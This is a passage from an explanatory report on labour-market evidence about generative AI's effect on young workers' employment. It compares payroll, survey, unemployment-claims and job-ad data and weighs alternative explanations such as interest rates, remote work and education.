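| Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI) | Jobs, hires, separations and pay by industry, state and age, from employers' reports | No | Exposure known only by industry |
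| Unemployment-insurance claims | Applications for benefits after a job loss | Yes, in California's files | Omits people who were never hired |

Because the QWI do not record workers' occupations, researchers give each industry the average exposure score of its occupations. As a result, a law firm's partners and receptionists get the same score, and a construction company's receptionist gets a lower score than a law firm's receptionist.

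The Current Population Survey (CPS) records occupations, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in any month. The typical random error in a count is about the square root of the count, so a count of 36 developers has an error of about 6, or 17%. The typical error in the change between two separate samples of that size is about 24%, so a real fall of 10% would be hard to distinguish from random error. CPS estimates for young people in single occupations often change by 20% or more from month to month.

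A survey would need to sample about 2,500 developers to reduce the error in a single count of them to 2%. Researchers therefore pool many occupations and months, which makes it harder to tell when a change began or which jobs it affected. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, calculated that even their pooled CPS comparison for November 2022 to June 2025 could reliably detect only a gap of about 11% or more.

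### Yale's test of the occupational mix

The Budget Lab at Yale uses the CPS for a broader question that does not depend on small groups. It measures how far the whole mix of occupations has shifted since ChatGPT came out, using a dissimilarity index. The index is half the sum of the absolute changes in each occupation's share of employment:

D = ½ × Σ |share later − share at the start|.

Here is an invented economy with three occupations.

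| Occupation | Share at the start | Share later | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office clerks | 50% | 46% | 4 points |
| Nurses | 30% | 33% | 3 points |
| Programmers | 20% | 21% | 1 point |

The changes add up to 8 points, so the index is 4, meaning 4% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the original mix. The formula halves the sum because every point one occupation gains is a point another loses.

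The Yale Budget Lab compares how the mix of occupations has changed since November 2022 with how it changed over similar periods after computers and the internet arrived. Its first report came out on 1 October 2025, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*. After 33 months, the mix had changed slightly faster than in the earlier periods, but the acceleration had begun before ChatGPT. The share of workers in jobs highly exposed to AI was steady, and unemployed people were no more likely than before to have come from those jobs. In its update of 14 October 2026, the Lab again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, as EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reported. Shifts in the occupational mix still did not clearly track the arrival of AI at work.

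The index would detect a large shift of workers between occupations, but it misses other kinds of change. If every occupation shrank by a tenth, the shares would stay the same and the index would be zero. It would also be zero if accounting firms stopped hiring 23-year-olds and hired 45-year-olds for the same jobs instead. Sampling error can make the index rise even when nothing has changed, because the formula ignores the sign of each change, so random errors in the shares do not cancel out.

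The changes in ADP's records are too small for this test to detect. In the extreme case, where AI has moved 52 of every 1,000 young workers into a different occupation, about 18,000 people would have moved, or 0.4% of the ADP sample. The index would rise by at most 0.4 points. The Yale team acknowledged this limit in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*, comparing its method to one that might miss a small stove fire but would notice the house burning down.

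### Unemployment among exposed workers and graduates

In a 2025 study for the Economic Innovation Group, Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag used the CPS to compare unemployment across exposure quintiles. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, has extended their analysis to 2026. Since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed quintile and 0.85 points in the least exposed. The difference-in-differences estimate is therefore −0.08 points, close to zero and slightly better for exposed workers.

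That comparison uses Felten's exposure score. Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again* reports that three of the original study's five measures showed no detectable difference in unemployment, while the other two showed a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 points. These results rule out a large rise in unemployment specific to exposed occupations. They are much weaker evidence about new graduates, who often have no previous occupation for the survey to record.

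Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, avoided this problem by grouping people by education instead of occupation. They used CPS data up to August 2026 on people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying. Graduates' unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher from June to August, when a new class is looking for work, than in the rest of the year. Comparing August with March would make this seasonal rise look like a worsening job market, so they compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers.

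Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without a degree. Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who said they wanted a job but were not actively looking, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed". Including them raises the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but this wider measure did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

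This is better evidence on new graduates than unemployment by occupation, but the sample is still small. Suppose 1,500 different graduates answer the survey over one summer and 8% are unemployed. The margin of error on the change between two summers like this is about 1.9 points either way, so a rise from 8% to 9.5% could go undetected, though a doubling would be clear.

Unemployment can also stay flat while young people lose access to jobs exposed to AI, because they may take other work. Meng and Chen found that 72.3% of people aged 22 to 25 had a job in the first ten months of 2022 and 72.0% between July 2025 and September 2026. Irwin and Brown (2026) suggested in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI may slow hiring rather than raise unemployment.

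### Layoffs in California

Claims for unemployment benefits track layoffs more directly than the unemployment rate does. For the *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) worked with California's employment department to match new claims to two measures of AI exposure, one based on potential use and the other on observed use.

California saw no statewide surge in unemployment claims from workers in AI-exposed occupations up to May 2026, and these workers' share of all claims was not significantly higher than before the pandemic. But claims from college-educated workers in highly exposed occupations rose after ChatGPT's release and stayed high, while the trend in claims from workers in less exposed occupations did not noticeably change. Claims from exposed workers also rose sharply in the San Francisco Bay Area, and were particularly high across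 the state in information and professional services.

These increases could reflect AI, but a slump in technology companies would also produce them, and the claims do not include the employer's reason for cutting a job. The most recent figures do not suggest that the problem is growing. In the September 2026 update, the three-month average of claims from highly exposed occupations fell by 4.4%, to about 49,900, on the potential-use measure and by 9.1%, to about 65,300, on the observed-use measure.

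California's results differ from ADP's, which show that separation rates fell for young workers in exposed jobs. The two sources cover different people. California's claims come from workers of all ages, and a graduate who has never had a job usually can't file one. Even a severe fall in entry-level hiring would therefore barely show up in the claims.

### Young workers in employers' records

Tucker (2026), a working paper for the US Census Bureau, used the QWI, which record hiring, to compare young workers across industries. Meng and Chen cite its main result as a 12.4% decline in young workers' employment in exposed industries by the second quarter of 2025. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary of the paper, hiring of young workers in these industries fell soon after ChatGPT's release, although some of the trends may have begun earlier.

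Meng and Chen rebuilt Tucker's hiring and separation measures for workers aged 22 to 24, comparing the most exposed fifth of industries with the rest. By early 2025, the number of new hires who were still on the payroll at the end of the quarter had fallen by about 18% relative to other industries. Part of that fall reflects a smaller young workforce, which needs fewer replacements. The hiring rate fell by about 6%, and the separation rate hardly changed. The decline in ADP's records also came from hiring.

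Their main estimate is a triple difference, which adds a comparison with older workers. They take the change in young workers' employment in exposed industries minus the change in other industries, then subtract the same difference for workers aged 35 to 44. This removes anything that affects both age groups in the exposed industries equally, such as falling demand for those industries' products. Meng and Chen then applied the same method to the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions and the years after them. The table covers the 21 states with data for all three periods, with figures in log points.

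| Change in employment | 2001 recession | 2008–09 recession | Since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10.8 | −25.9 | −14.3 |
| Young, other industries | +6.2 | −9.0 | +8.2 |
| Older, exposed industries | −6.8 | −7.7 | +2.3 |
| Older, other industries | −6.5 | −10.1 | +6.9 |
| Triple difference | −16.8 | −19.3 | −17.8 |

The recent triple-difference estimate is equivalent to a shortfall of about 16%, and the two earlier recessions produced gaps of similar size without generative AI. Young people in these industries seem to do worse whenever employers cut back, so a gap between them and older workers is not a distinctive sign of AI.

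The recent gap differs from the earlier ones in two ways. In the earlier recessions, employment in exposed industries fell for both age groups, but since 2022 it has fallen only for the young. The recent period also contains no comparable recession. Meng and Chen measured the same gap over 30 three-year windows that avoided the 2007–09 recession, and nearly all of the results were between −8.4 and +8.3 points. The recent gap of −17.8 points is well outside that range.

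It is less clear that exposure to AI distinguishes the losing industries. Meng and Chen shuffled the "exposed" label among industries at random 999 times to see how often chance would produce a gap as large as the real one. This almost never happened when they shuffled across all industries (p = 0.002), but it happened about 12% of the time when they shuffled only within broad sectors. The gap could therefore reflect something else that affected whole sectors with many exposed industries. They also designed the historical comparisons after seeing their main estimates, so those comparisons deserve less weight than a test planned in advance.

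The finding that hiring caused the decline depends on how researchers count hires. Someone who starts in July and leaves in August counts as both a hire and a separation but never appears on a quarter-end payroll. In Meng and Chen's data, hires and separations together contributed −23.7 points to the triple difference, and other factors, including workers ageing out of the group, offset some of it. If they count every hire, separations account for 19.1 of the 23.7 points. If they count only hires still employed at the end of the quarter, hiring accounts for 14.8. The total is the same under both definitions, so the choice of definition determines whether a study attributes most of it to hiring or to separations.

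In exposed industries, young workers' hiring rate did not fall by a larger proportion than older workers' rate, and if anything it held up better. Young workers' employment can still fall more, because a narrow age group depends more on new hires. An equal hiring slowdown across all ages could therefore open an age gap in employment even if no employer decided to avoid young workers.

### The same comparison in the CPS

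The CPS records occupations, so Meng and Chen could use it for a comparison closer to the one in the ADP data. They compared people aged 22 to 25 with people aged 30 to 49, in the most exposed fifth of occupations and in all others. The triple difference was −1.8 points from November 2022 to June 2025, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and −12.7 points from July 2025 to September 2026, which is statistically significant.

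The number of young people in exposed occupations barely changed between 2022 and the later period (+0.2 points). The gap opened because employment grew by 7.9 points among young people in other occupations and by 8.6 points among older people in the exposed ones. ADP's records, by contrast, show that the number of young people in exposed jobs fell.

The CPS result is also sensitive to method. When Meng and Chen gave every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight, instead of adding up employment first, the gap shrank to −2.0 points and was no longer statistically significant. The QWI gap held up under the same change. With Anthropic's observed exposure in place of the 2023 scores, the CPS gap was −7.6 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The CPS therefore supports the direction of ADP's finding, but not its size.

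### Why ADP shows a larger gap than the American Community Survey

The ACS has a much larger sample than the CPS, so it offers the best check on the size of the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with ADP's records for workers aged 22 to 25, using the same exposure quintiles and the change from 2022 to 2024. In ADP's records, employment growth was 13.2 points lower in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed. In the ACS it was 2.2 points lower, with a 95% interval from 5.5 points lower to 1.1 points higher.

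Sampling error cannot account for the difference, because ADP's figure is more than six standard errors from the ACS estimate. Differences in who counts as a worker don't explain it either. Limiting the ACS to civilian employees who work full-time, as in the ADP sample, gave a gap of −0.019, slightly further from ADP's.

The mix of industries explains more. The next table shows the gap between the most and least exposed quintiles within five broad sectors.

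| Sector | Share of young jobs, ACS | Share of young jobs, ADP | Gap, ACS | Gap, ADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and finance | 21.5% | 34.0% | −0.213 | −0.231 |
| Goods-producing | 19.5% | 22.9% | +0.057 | −0.037 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | 20.8% | 18.1% | −0.049 | −0.109 |
| Education, health and public administration | 24.4% | 15.5% | +0.245 | −0.074 |
| Leisure and other services | 13.7% | 9.6% | −0.015 | −0.080 |

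The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, which include many of the jobs in the AI debate. ADP's sample overrepresents these sectors, which slightly enlarges its overall gap. The average of ADP's five sector gaps is −0.126 when weighted by ADP's own sector shares and −0.109 when weighted by the ACS shares. By this rough calculation, the sector mix explains about 0.017 of the 0.110 difference between the sources.

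Most of the disagreement between the ACS and ADP is in education, health and public administration. In these sectors, employment of young workers in the least exposed jobs fell by 12% over two years in the ACS but rose by 15% in the ADP data. Part of the fall in the ACS may come from the way the Census Bureau weights responses. Each respondent represents a number of people, so a lower weight makes a group look smaller even if nobody in it has lost a job. The weights changed when the Bureau revised its population estimates for 2024, mainly because it changed how it estimates immigration. The revision most affected people who live in someone else's household, and young workers in the least exposed jobs are more likely to live this way.

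Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by counting respondents without weights. Employment of young workers in the sector's least exposed jobs then grew by 5% instead of shrinking by 12%, and the overall ACS gap widened from −0.022 to −0.047. This removes a little under a quarter of the difference between the ACS and ADP figures. Unweighted counts are only a diagnostic because they also change with the number of people who answer the survey. Even if the effects of the weights and the sector mix can be added together, they explain less than half of the difference.

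The remaining possible explanations concern which firms are in the ADP sample. Letting firms enter and leave the sample barely changes the pattern by age and exposure, but that check covers only ADP's clients. If graduates who would once have joined an established company now join a new one that uses other payroll software, the ADP data would show a fall in employment that the ACS would not.

Firm size is harder to test because the ADP sample contains few very small firms and the ACS doesn't ask how large a person's employer is. The QWI cover small and new firms and still show a large decline for young workers, so the mix of firms in the ADP sample probably did not create the pattern. But the QWI can't show how much that mix enlarged the decline, because they measure exposure by industry.

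The ACS comparison stops in 2024, possibly before most of the change reached the national data. In the QWI, the triple difference with the 2023 scores averaged −7.6 points from early 2023 to mid-2025 and −15.6 points in the second half of 2025. In the CPS, the gap appears only after mid-2025. Repeating the ACS comparison with the 2025 survey would test whether it ended too early, since the gap should widen if the national data are following ADP's with a delay. None of the US sources provides frequent records of both age and occupation for the whole workforce, which would be needed to test whether young workers have moved to firms outside the ADP sample.

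## Other explanations for weaker hiring since 2022

The ADP payroll records and the national data generally show that young people have lost ground in the occupations AI could affect most, though by different amounts, but they don't show why. Occupations with high exposure scores are mostly office jobs with a lot of computer work, and other changes besides AI have affected those jobs since 2020. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates, companies reversed their pandemic hiring, remote work became common, the pandemic disrupted schooling, and the US changed how it taxes research spending.

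Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by adding controls to their comparison of occupations. With a control for education, for example, the regression compares occupations with similar shares of college graduates. The table shows, in percentage points, how far employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile fell behind growth in the least exposed quintile between November 2022 and June 2026.

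| Control | Firms present since 2018 | Standard error | Firms present since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 | −17.4 |
| Share of job ads offering remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 | −18.5 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 | 4.0 | −17.1 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 | −5.9 |
| Interest rates, remote-work ads and degrees together | −8.0 | 5.7 | −5.1 |

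Only the education control changes the estimate much. The other controls may make little difference because the explanations they test are wrong, or because they measure the relevant factors poorly.

### Interest rates and timing

Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, which sells AI products, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026) that rising interest rates explain the slowdown better than AI does. They used 238 million US job ads from September 2019 to August 2025 and the same exposure quintiles as the ADP study. Ads for the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year, but ChatGPT did not come out until November. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022 and had raised them by more than 5 percentage points by the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026).

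They also doubt that companies could have reacted to ChatGPT so fast. Almost half of the employment decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had opened ChatGPT's programming interface only that March, and it did not sell a corporate version with data protection until August. In late 2023, fewer than 10% of large US businesses told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

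A general hiring freeze could produce the age pattern without AI, because the 22–25 group depends heavily on new hires. For example, if an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age hires nobody for a year and lays nobody off, the 22–25 group shrinks by 25% and every other age group stays level. Ads for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, and the junior ones stabilized sooner. If companies were using AI in place of juniors, junior ads should have fallen further than senior ones.

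Job ads are an imperfect guide to hiring. Iscenko and Curto Millet note that ads for exposed occupations also fell more than others in early 2020, and take this as a sign that these jobs are sensitive to downturns. But in ADP's records, hiring rates fell less in exposed jobs than elsewhere during the pandemic.

In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) found similar timing in another source, US unemployment-insurance records. They estimated the monthly probability that a worker in a given occupation and state claims benefits. This risk is usually 20% to 80% lower in AI-exposed occupations. From early 2022 it rose in the most exposed occupations, sharply narrowing the gap, and it levelled off after ChatGPT's release. Earlier AI tools are an unlikely cause, because the risk also rose for office staff and engineers, while GitHub's Copilot,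 which became publicly available in June 2022, completes computer code.

Frank and colleagues then tested how much of this interest rates could explain. ChatGPT's release appeared to have a large and highly significant negative effect on exposed occupations when they ignored rates. That effect disappeared once they allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to the federal funds rate.

This is a good argument against using ChatGPT's release date to identify AI's effect, but weaker evidence that interest rates were the cause. The rate rose steeply for about a year and a half and then stayed high, so anything else that changed over those months would also match its timing. Frank and colleagues do not claim to know which force was decisive. Their records also leave out graduates who have never had a job, which matters because ADP's records suggest that the problem for young workers is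 hiring rather than layoffs.

In an analysis of 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles, the graduating classes of 2013 to 2020 all entered the jobs most exposed to AI at nearly the same pace. The classes of 2021 and 2022 entered them at lower rates, and the shortfall began months before ChatGPT's release. Both classes were also underrepresented in better-paid jobs, which suggests a broader slump in graduate hiring.

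To test whether interest rates explain the payroll results, Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for how strongly employment in each occupation responds to monetary policy, using estimates by Zens and co-authors that Iscenko and Curto Millet had suggested. The control hardly changed the coefficient, from −0.179 to −0.178, because AI-exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is highly sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI.

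Both sides cite a study by Zens and co-authors. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite it for the finding that rate rises hit workers with easily automated tasks harder. Since the study dates from 2020, its easily automated tasks are not necessarily the ones a chatbot can do. Iscenko and Curto Millet also argue that information, finance and professional services are especially sensitive to the cost of capital. These sectors employ about 38% of workers in the most exposed quintile, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed.

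The payroll test could easily miss that kind of sensitivity because the estimates come from rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflect industries that produce goods. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen add that the estimates cover broader occupational groups than the AI scores and do not distinguish young workers from old. A software company that was spending cheap investor money in 2021 may respond to higher rates quite differently from how a builder did in an earlier rate cycle.

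The period after interest rates peaked provides better evidence. Rates stabilized and then fell, but the gap in ADP's records kept widening until mid-2026. If rates had been the main cause, the gap should have stopped growing, perhaps after a delay.

The Stanford researchers accept part of the timing argument. When they controlled for changes affecting whole firms, the decline became significant only in 2024, and they concluded that other factors probably caused at least some of the earlier fall. A 2024 start would also have given companies time to adopt AI. However, this result came before their data was corrected, and the corrections changed the within-firm estimates more than any others.

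The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market, in which new entrants suffer first because they depend on vacancies. This related explanation doesn't rely on any special sensitivity to interest rates, and it fits the general weakness in young people's employment. On its own, though, it doesn't explain why their employment grew by about 10% in the less exposed occupations in ADP's data.

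### The pandemic boom and the research tax rule

Companies hired heavily for computer-based work during the pandemic, so some later decline was likely with or without AI. In the extended ADP sample, which goes back to 2018, employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points from its 2018–2019 level to a peak in mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The end of the hiring boom could explain about 13 points of that fall, but the other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level.

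Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a correction should have stopped once the old level returned, around November 2022. Instead, the decline continued for more than three years. This is a strong argument against a simple return to normal, but the decline did not speed up when ChatGPT arrived, which is a problem for the AI explanation. Exposed jobs lost 13 points in the roughly 29 months before ChatGPT, or about 0.45 points a month, and 17 points in the 43 months after it, or about 0.40 a month. If the earlier fall was a correction that would have ended by itself, something new must have kept it going. If it was the start of a longer trend, ChatGPT may have changed little.

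Companies could also have overcorrected for having too many recent graduates by hiring too few after 2022. In that case, exposed occupations should now have unusually many workers in their late twenties, because most people aged 22 to 25 in late 2022 were 26 to 29 by mid-2026. But employment of 26- to 30-year-olds also grew more slowly in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

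From tax year 2022, Section 174 of the US tax code required firms to deduct the cost of domestic research, including software developers' pay, over five years. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers could deduct only a tenth of that cost in the first year, because the five years start at the middle of the tax year. It would owe $189,000 in federal tax, at the 21% rate on $900,000 of taxable income, despite making no profit. Frank and colleagues mention the rule as a possible cause, but know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on employment.

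The rule can't explain much of the overall pattern, because most of the gap in ADP's records remains when technology firms are excluded. The gap also kept widening after firms could again deduct these costs immediately from 2025. Junior hiring has fallen by similar amounts in Britain, Canada and Australia, which have different tax laws.

### Remote work

The evidence from those countries comes from Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, who argue that remote work is the main reason companies hire fewer juniors. Junior staff need supervision and learn from colleagues, and both are harder at a distance. In their model, a junior's value to the firm is

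(yearly surplus + p × value of a senior) / (r + p + q),

where p is the rate at which juniors become seniors, q the rate at which they leave, and r the discount rate.

Suppose a junior brings in $5,000 a year more than they cost, a senior is worth $100,000 to the firm, p is 0.25, q is 0.20 and r is 0.05. The junior is then worth $30,000 / 0.5 = $60,000. If remote work lowers p to 0.15 and the extra supervision uses up the $5,000, the junior's value falls to $15,000 / 0.4 = $37,500. In the model, with equal recruitment costs, the junior share of hires would fall from 37.5% to about 27% without any effect from AI.

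Lambert and Schindler tested remote work as an explanation for weaker hiring, using 243 million new hires, mostly from LinkedIn profiles, and 407 million job ads from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They measured an occupation's remote-work exposure as the share of its ads that offered remote or hybrid work in 2021–22. Across occupations, this share has a rank correlation of 0.77 with AI exposure. Software developers score high on both measures and electricians low on both, so a study that includes only AI exposure would partly capture any effect of remote work.

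The next table shows how many percentage points the junior share of new hires changes when exposure rises by one standard deviation. It also includes the Stanford researchers' attempt to repeat the analysis with ADP data.

| Data and exposure | Estimated separately | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Schindler, remote work | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| Lambert and Schindler, AI | −1.34 | −0.41 |
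| ADP in 2025, remote work | −0.32 | +0.59 |
| ADP in 2025, AI | −1.06 | −1.52 |

When the regression leaves out remote work, the AI estimate also includes part of remote work's association with junior hiring. With standardized scores, it equals the AI estimate from the joint regression plus the joint remote-work estimate times the correlation between the two scores. A correlation of 0.66 in the regression sample reproduces Lambert and Schindler's result: −0.41 + 0.66 × (−1.42) ≈ −1.35. About 70% of the apparent AI effect in their data therefore comes from the overlap with remote work.

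The researchers also found that firms that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021–22 later shifted their hiring towards experienced workers by 1.0 to 1.3 points more than other firms with a similar mix of occupations. They had no equivalent measure of AI adoption, so they had to compare a forecast, AI exposure, with a measure of what employers were already doing. Their simulations suggested that errors in the AI scores were unlikely to explain the result, but the simulations assumed random errors, and AI raters may share systematic mistakes.

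Research on young graduates supports the remote-work explanation. Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6% in March 2026, up from 3.6% in March 2019 (New York Fed, 2026). In *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026), Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais reported that between 2017–19 and 2022–24, young graduates' unemployment rose by almost 1 percentage point in occupations that people can do remotely. In other occupations, the gap between young and older graduates returned to normal soon after 2020. By their rough calculation, remote work explains 64% of the overall rise.

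Records from one large company show the mechanism more directly. The company hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed. When the offices reopened, it went back to hiring them, except on teams spread across locations. A general fall in demand would not explain that exception. But this is only one company, and the 64% attributed to remote work includes the effects of any other change that affected the same occupations.

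The Stanford replication contradicts Lambert and Schindler. When the Stanford researchers put the AI and remote-work measures into the same regression on ADP data, the AI estimate grew and the remote-work estimate turned positive. They also found slower growth for exposed young workers in jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. A weakness of the replication is that the joint regression's AI estimate for 2018 was already −0.59 relative to 2019, so exposed occupations were moving differently before the pandemic or ChatGPT.

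Since the method is the same, Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to the data. One likely reason is that Lambert and Schindler use a classification that infers seniority from job titles and work history, while the replication defines "junior" by age. If a remote company replaces a 22-year-old in a first job with a 25-year-old who has three years' experience, the junior share can fall in Lambert and Schindler's data and stay the same in the replication's. Giving trainees more senior titles could also lower the junior share in Lambert and Schindler's data, even if the company hires the same people.

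The datasets also differ in coverage. Online profile data leave out people who do not post a profile, and the ADP analysis sample covers only established firms that use ADP for payroll. Differences between countries are a less likely cause, because Lambert and Schindler found the remote-work effect on hiring in the United States as well.

The remote work and AI explanations may also be connected. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming argues that remote work broke junior jobs into routine digital tasks that a machine can read. Research that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite finds that firms with remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. If so, controlling for remote work also removes part of AI's effect.

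### Education

The same difficulty is greatest for education. With a control for the share of workers who have a degree, the gap narrows from −17.9 to −9.1 points and is statistically significant only at the 10% level. In the sample of firms present since 2021, it narrows further to −5.9 points and is no longer significant.

The degree share could be a confounder, meaning it is related to AI exposure but also affects hiring independently. The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, so recent graduates may have weaker skills, and employers may hire fewer of them whether or not the employers use AI. In that case, the smaller estimate is the better one.

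Companies could also be hiring fewer graduates because AI can do the work those graduates learned to do. In that case, controlling for degrees removes the effect that the researchers are trying to measure, and the estimate of −17.9 would be closer to the truth. The regression can't separate these two cases, because occupations with many graduates lose young workers in both.

Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates helps a little. Where more than 70% of workers have a degree, employment of young workers has fallen overall, with only small differences by AI exposure. This looks like a general slump in graduate jobs. But where fewer than 30% have a degree, young employment has fallen in the most exposed occupations and grown in the least exposed. Graduates' skills can't explain that split. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* also reports that young adults'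 employment rates have lagged behind those of other workers at every level of education.

Frank and colleagues provide some evidence against the idea that AI has made graduates' knowledge less valuable. They used university syllabi to estimate how much each graduate's courses covered tasks that AI can do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates with more of this coursework found their first jobs faster, though the difference was tiny (0.024 standard deviations). The syllabi end in 2017, so the study provides little evidence about recent courses.

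Graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed quintile, so the data contain no direct comparison between, say, software developers and a barely exposed job that needs a degree. This helps explain why adding the education control raises the standard error from 3.6 to 5.3 points.

Controlling for interest rates and remote work as well as education narrows the gap only slightly more, to −8.0 points (a coefficient of −0.080). This estimate is not statistically significant, but its 95% interval runs from about −19 to +3 points, which includes both no effect and the full −17.9 points.

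### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The tax rule and the end of the pandemic boom are too limited to explain most of the decline. Interest rates could well have started the slowdown in 2022, but they do not explain well why the gap kept growing after rates fell. Remote work, a weaker market for graduates and AI all remain plausible explanations, and more than one may have contributed. Brookings also lists tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers among the ways occupations differ, and the ADP study controls for neither.

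The next few years of data should help separate the effect of remote work from that of AI. Remote work rose sharply once and then stayed high, so its effect on the 22–25 age group should level off as people hired before the pandemic age out of that group. If AI is the cause, the gap should keep widening as AI systems improve and more firms use them. In the latest ADP figures, the gap is still widening but more slowly, which does not yet favour either explanation.

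A more direct test would compare office-based firms that use AI heavily with remote firms that use little AI. Junior hiring should fall mostly in the first group if AI is the main cause, and mostly in the second if remote work is. The ADP researchers can't make this comparison because the firms in their files are anonymous, and Lambert and Schindler had no record of which firms had adopted AI.

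## Job advertisements and firms that adopt AI

Unlike payroll files, job advertisements sometimes show which employers use AI, because a company that wants to build AI into its work often has to recruit someone to do it. Researchers also use ads to track hiring plans, since an employer usually advertises a job weeks or months before the new hire appears on the payroll.

### What an advertisement records

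A job ad shows that an employer wanted to fill a job on a certain date, and it lists the tasks, the skills required and sometimes the pay. It doesn't show whether anyone got the job. One ad can cover twenty vacancies, a company can post the same vacancy several times, and many jobs go to people the company already knows. Recruitment agencies also advertise for other firms.

The number of ads can therefore be far from the number of hires. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Hosseini and Lichtinger matched 198.8 million US ads to the LinkedIn profiles of people who work at the same firms. Even after they dropped the 1% of firms with the most ads per hire, many of which were recruiters, their figures imply roughly seven ads for every new hire on LinkedIn. Some of the gap comes from hires who have no profile, but nobody knows how much.

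Generative AI may have further weakened the link between job ads and hiring. A manager who is unsure about hiring can now have a chatbot draft an ad in a minute instead of spending an hour writing it, so employers may post some ads with little intention of hiring. If this happens more in office jobs, counts of ads since 2023 understate how far hiring for jobs exposed to AI has fallen. Chandar lists AI's effect on how employers and candidates find each other as an open question.

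### Counts for exposed and junior jobs

In 2025 Revelio Labs, a company that collects job ads and online profiles, reported that US ads for entry-level jobs had fallen by more than 35% since January 2023. Employers cut back on advertising for all kinds of jobs after the boom of 2021 and 2022, so differences between occupations are more informative than the overall fall. According to Hosseini and Lichtinger's summary of the analysis, a 10-point increase in exposure to AI was associated with an 11% fall in demand for entry-level workers and a 7% rise for senior ones.

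This conflicts with Iscenko and Curto Millet's finding that junior and senior ads in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, starting before ChatGPT's release. Part of the disagreement may come from the databases' different methods for identifying junior jobs, since many ads do not state the level.

The economist Bouke Klein Teeselink studied millions of British ads and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025. King's College London's *New study reveals early impact of AI on job market in UK* (2025) gives his main estimates for the period after ChatGPT's release:

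- Ads for highly exposed occupations fell by 23.4%, and the salaries they offered fell by 6.3%, or £2,951.
- Employment at highly exposed firms fell by 4.5%, and junior employment by 5.8%.
- Highly exposed firms became 16.3 percentage points less likely to post any new vacancy.

Average pay at the exposed firms rose by more than £1,300 even though salaries in ads for exposed jobs fell. The firms had fewer junior staff, which raised the average, so the increase doesn't mean that anyone got a raise. Ads for software engineers and data analysts fell most, while ads for sales representatives rose slightly.

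Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey later analysed hundreds of millions of job ads in 39 countries. They found that ads fell by an average of 6.1% in occupations with many tasks that AI could automate, such as data entry, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). They argue that the effect depends on which parts of a job AI can do, as well as how many.

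All of these estimates rely on ranking jobs by exposure, so they share the weakness of the payroll comparisons. Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, found that the gap in ads that a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to ChatGPT disappears once they account for how suitable each job was for remote work.

### Firms that recruit people to bring in AI

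Hosseini and Lichtinger used the text of job ads to identify firms that use AI. They first flagged the 603,152 ads (0.3% of the total) that contained at least one term from a list that includes "ChatGPT", "LLM" and "prompt engineering". They then used an AI model to pick out the ads for a "GenAI integrator", someone who would bring generative AI into the firm's own work, and found 131,845. A firm counts as an adopter if it posted at least one of these integrator ads by March 2025.

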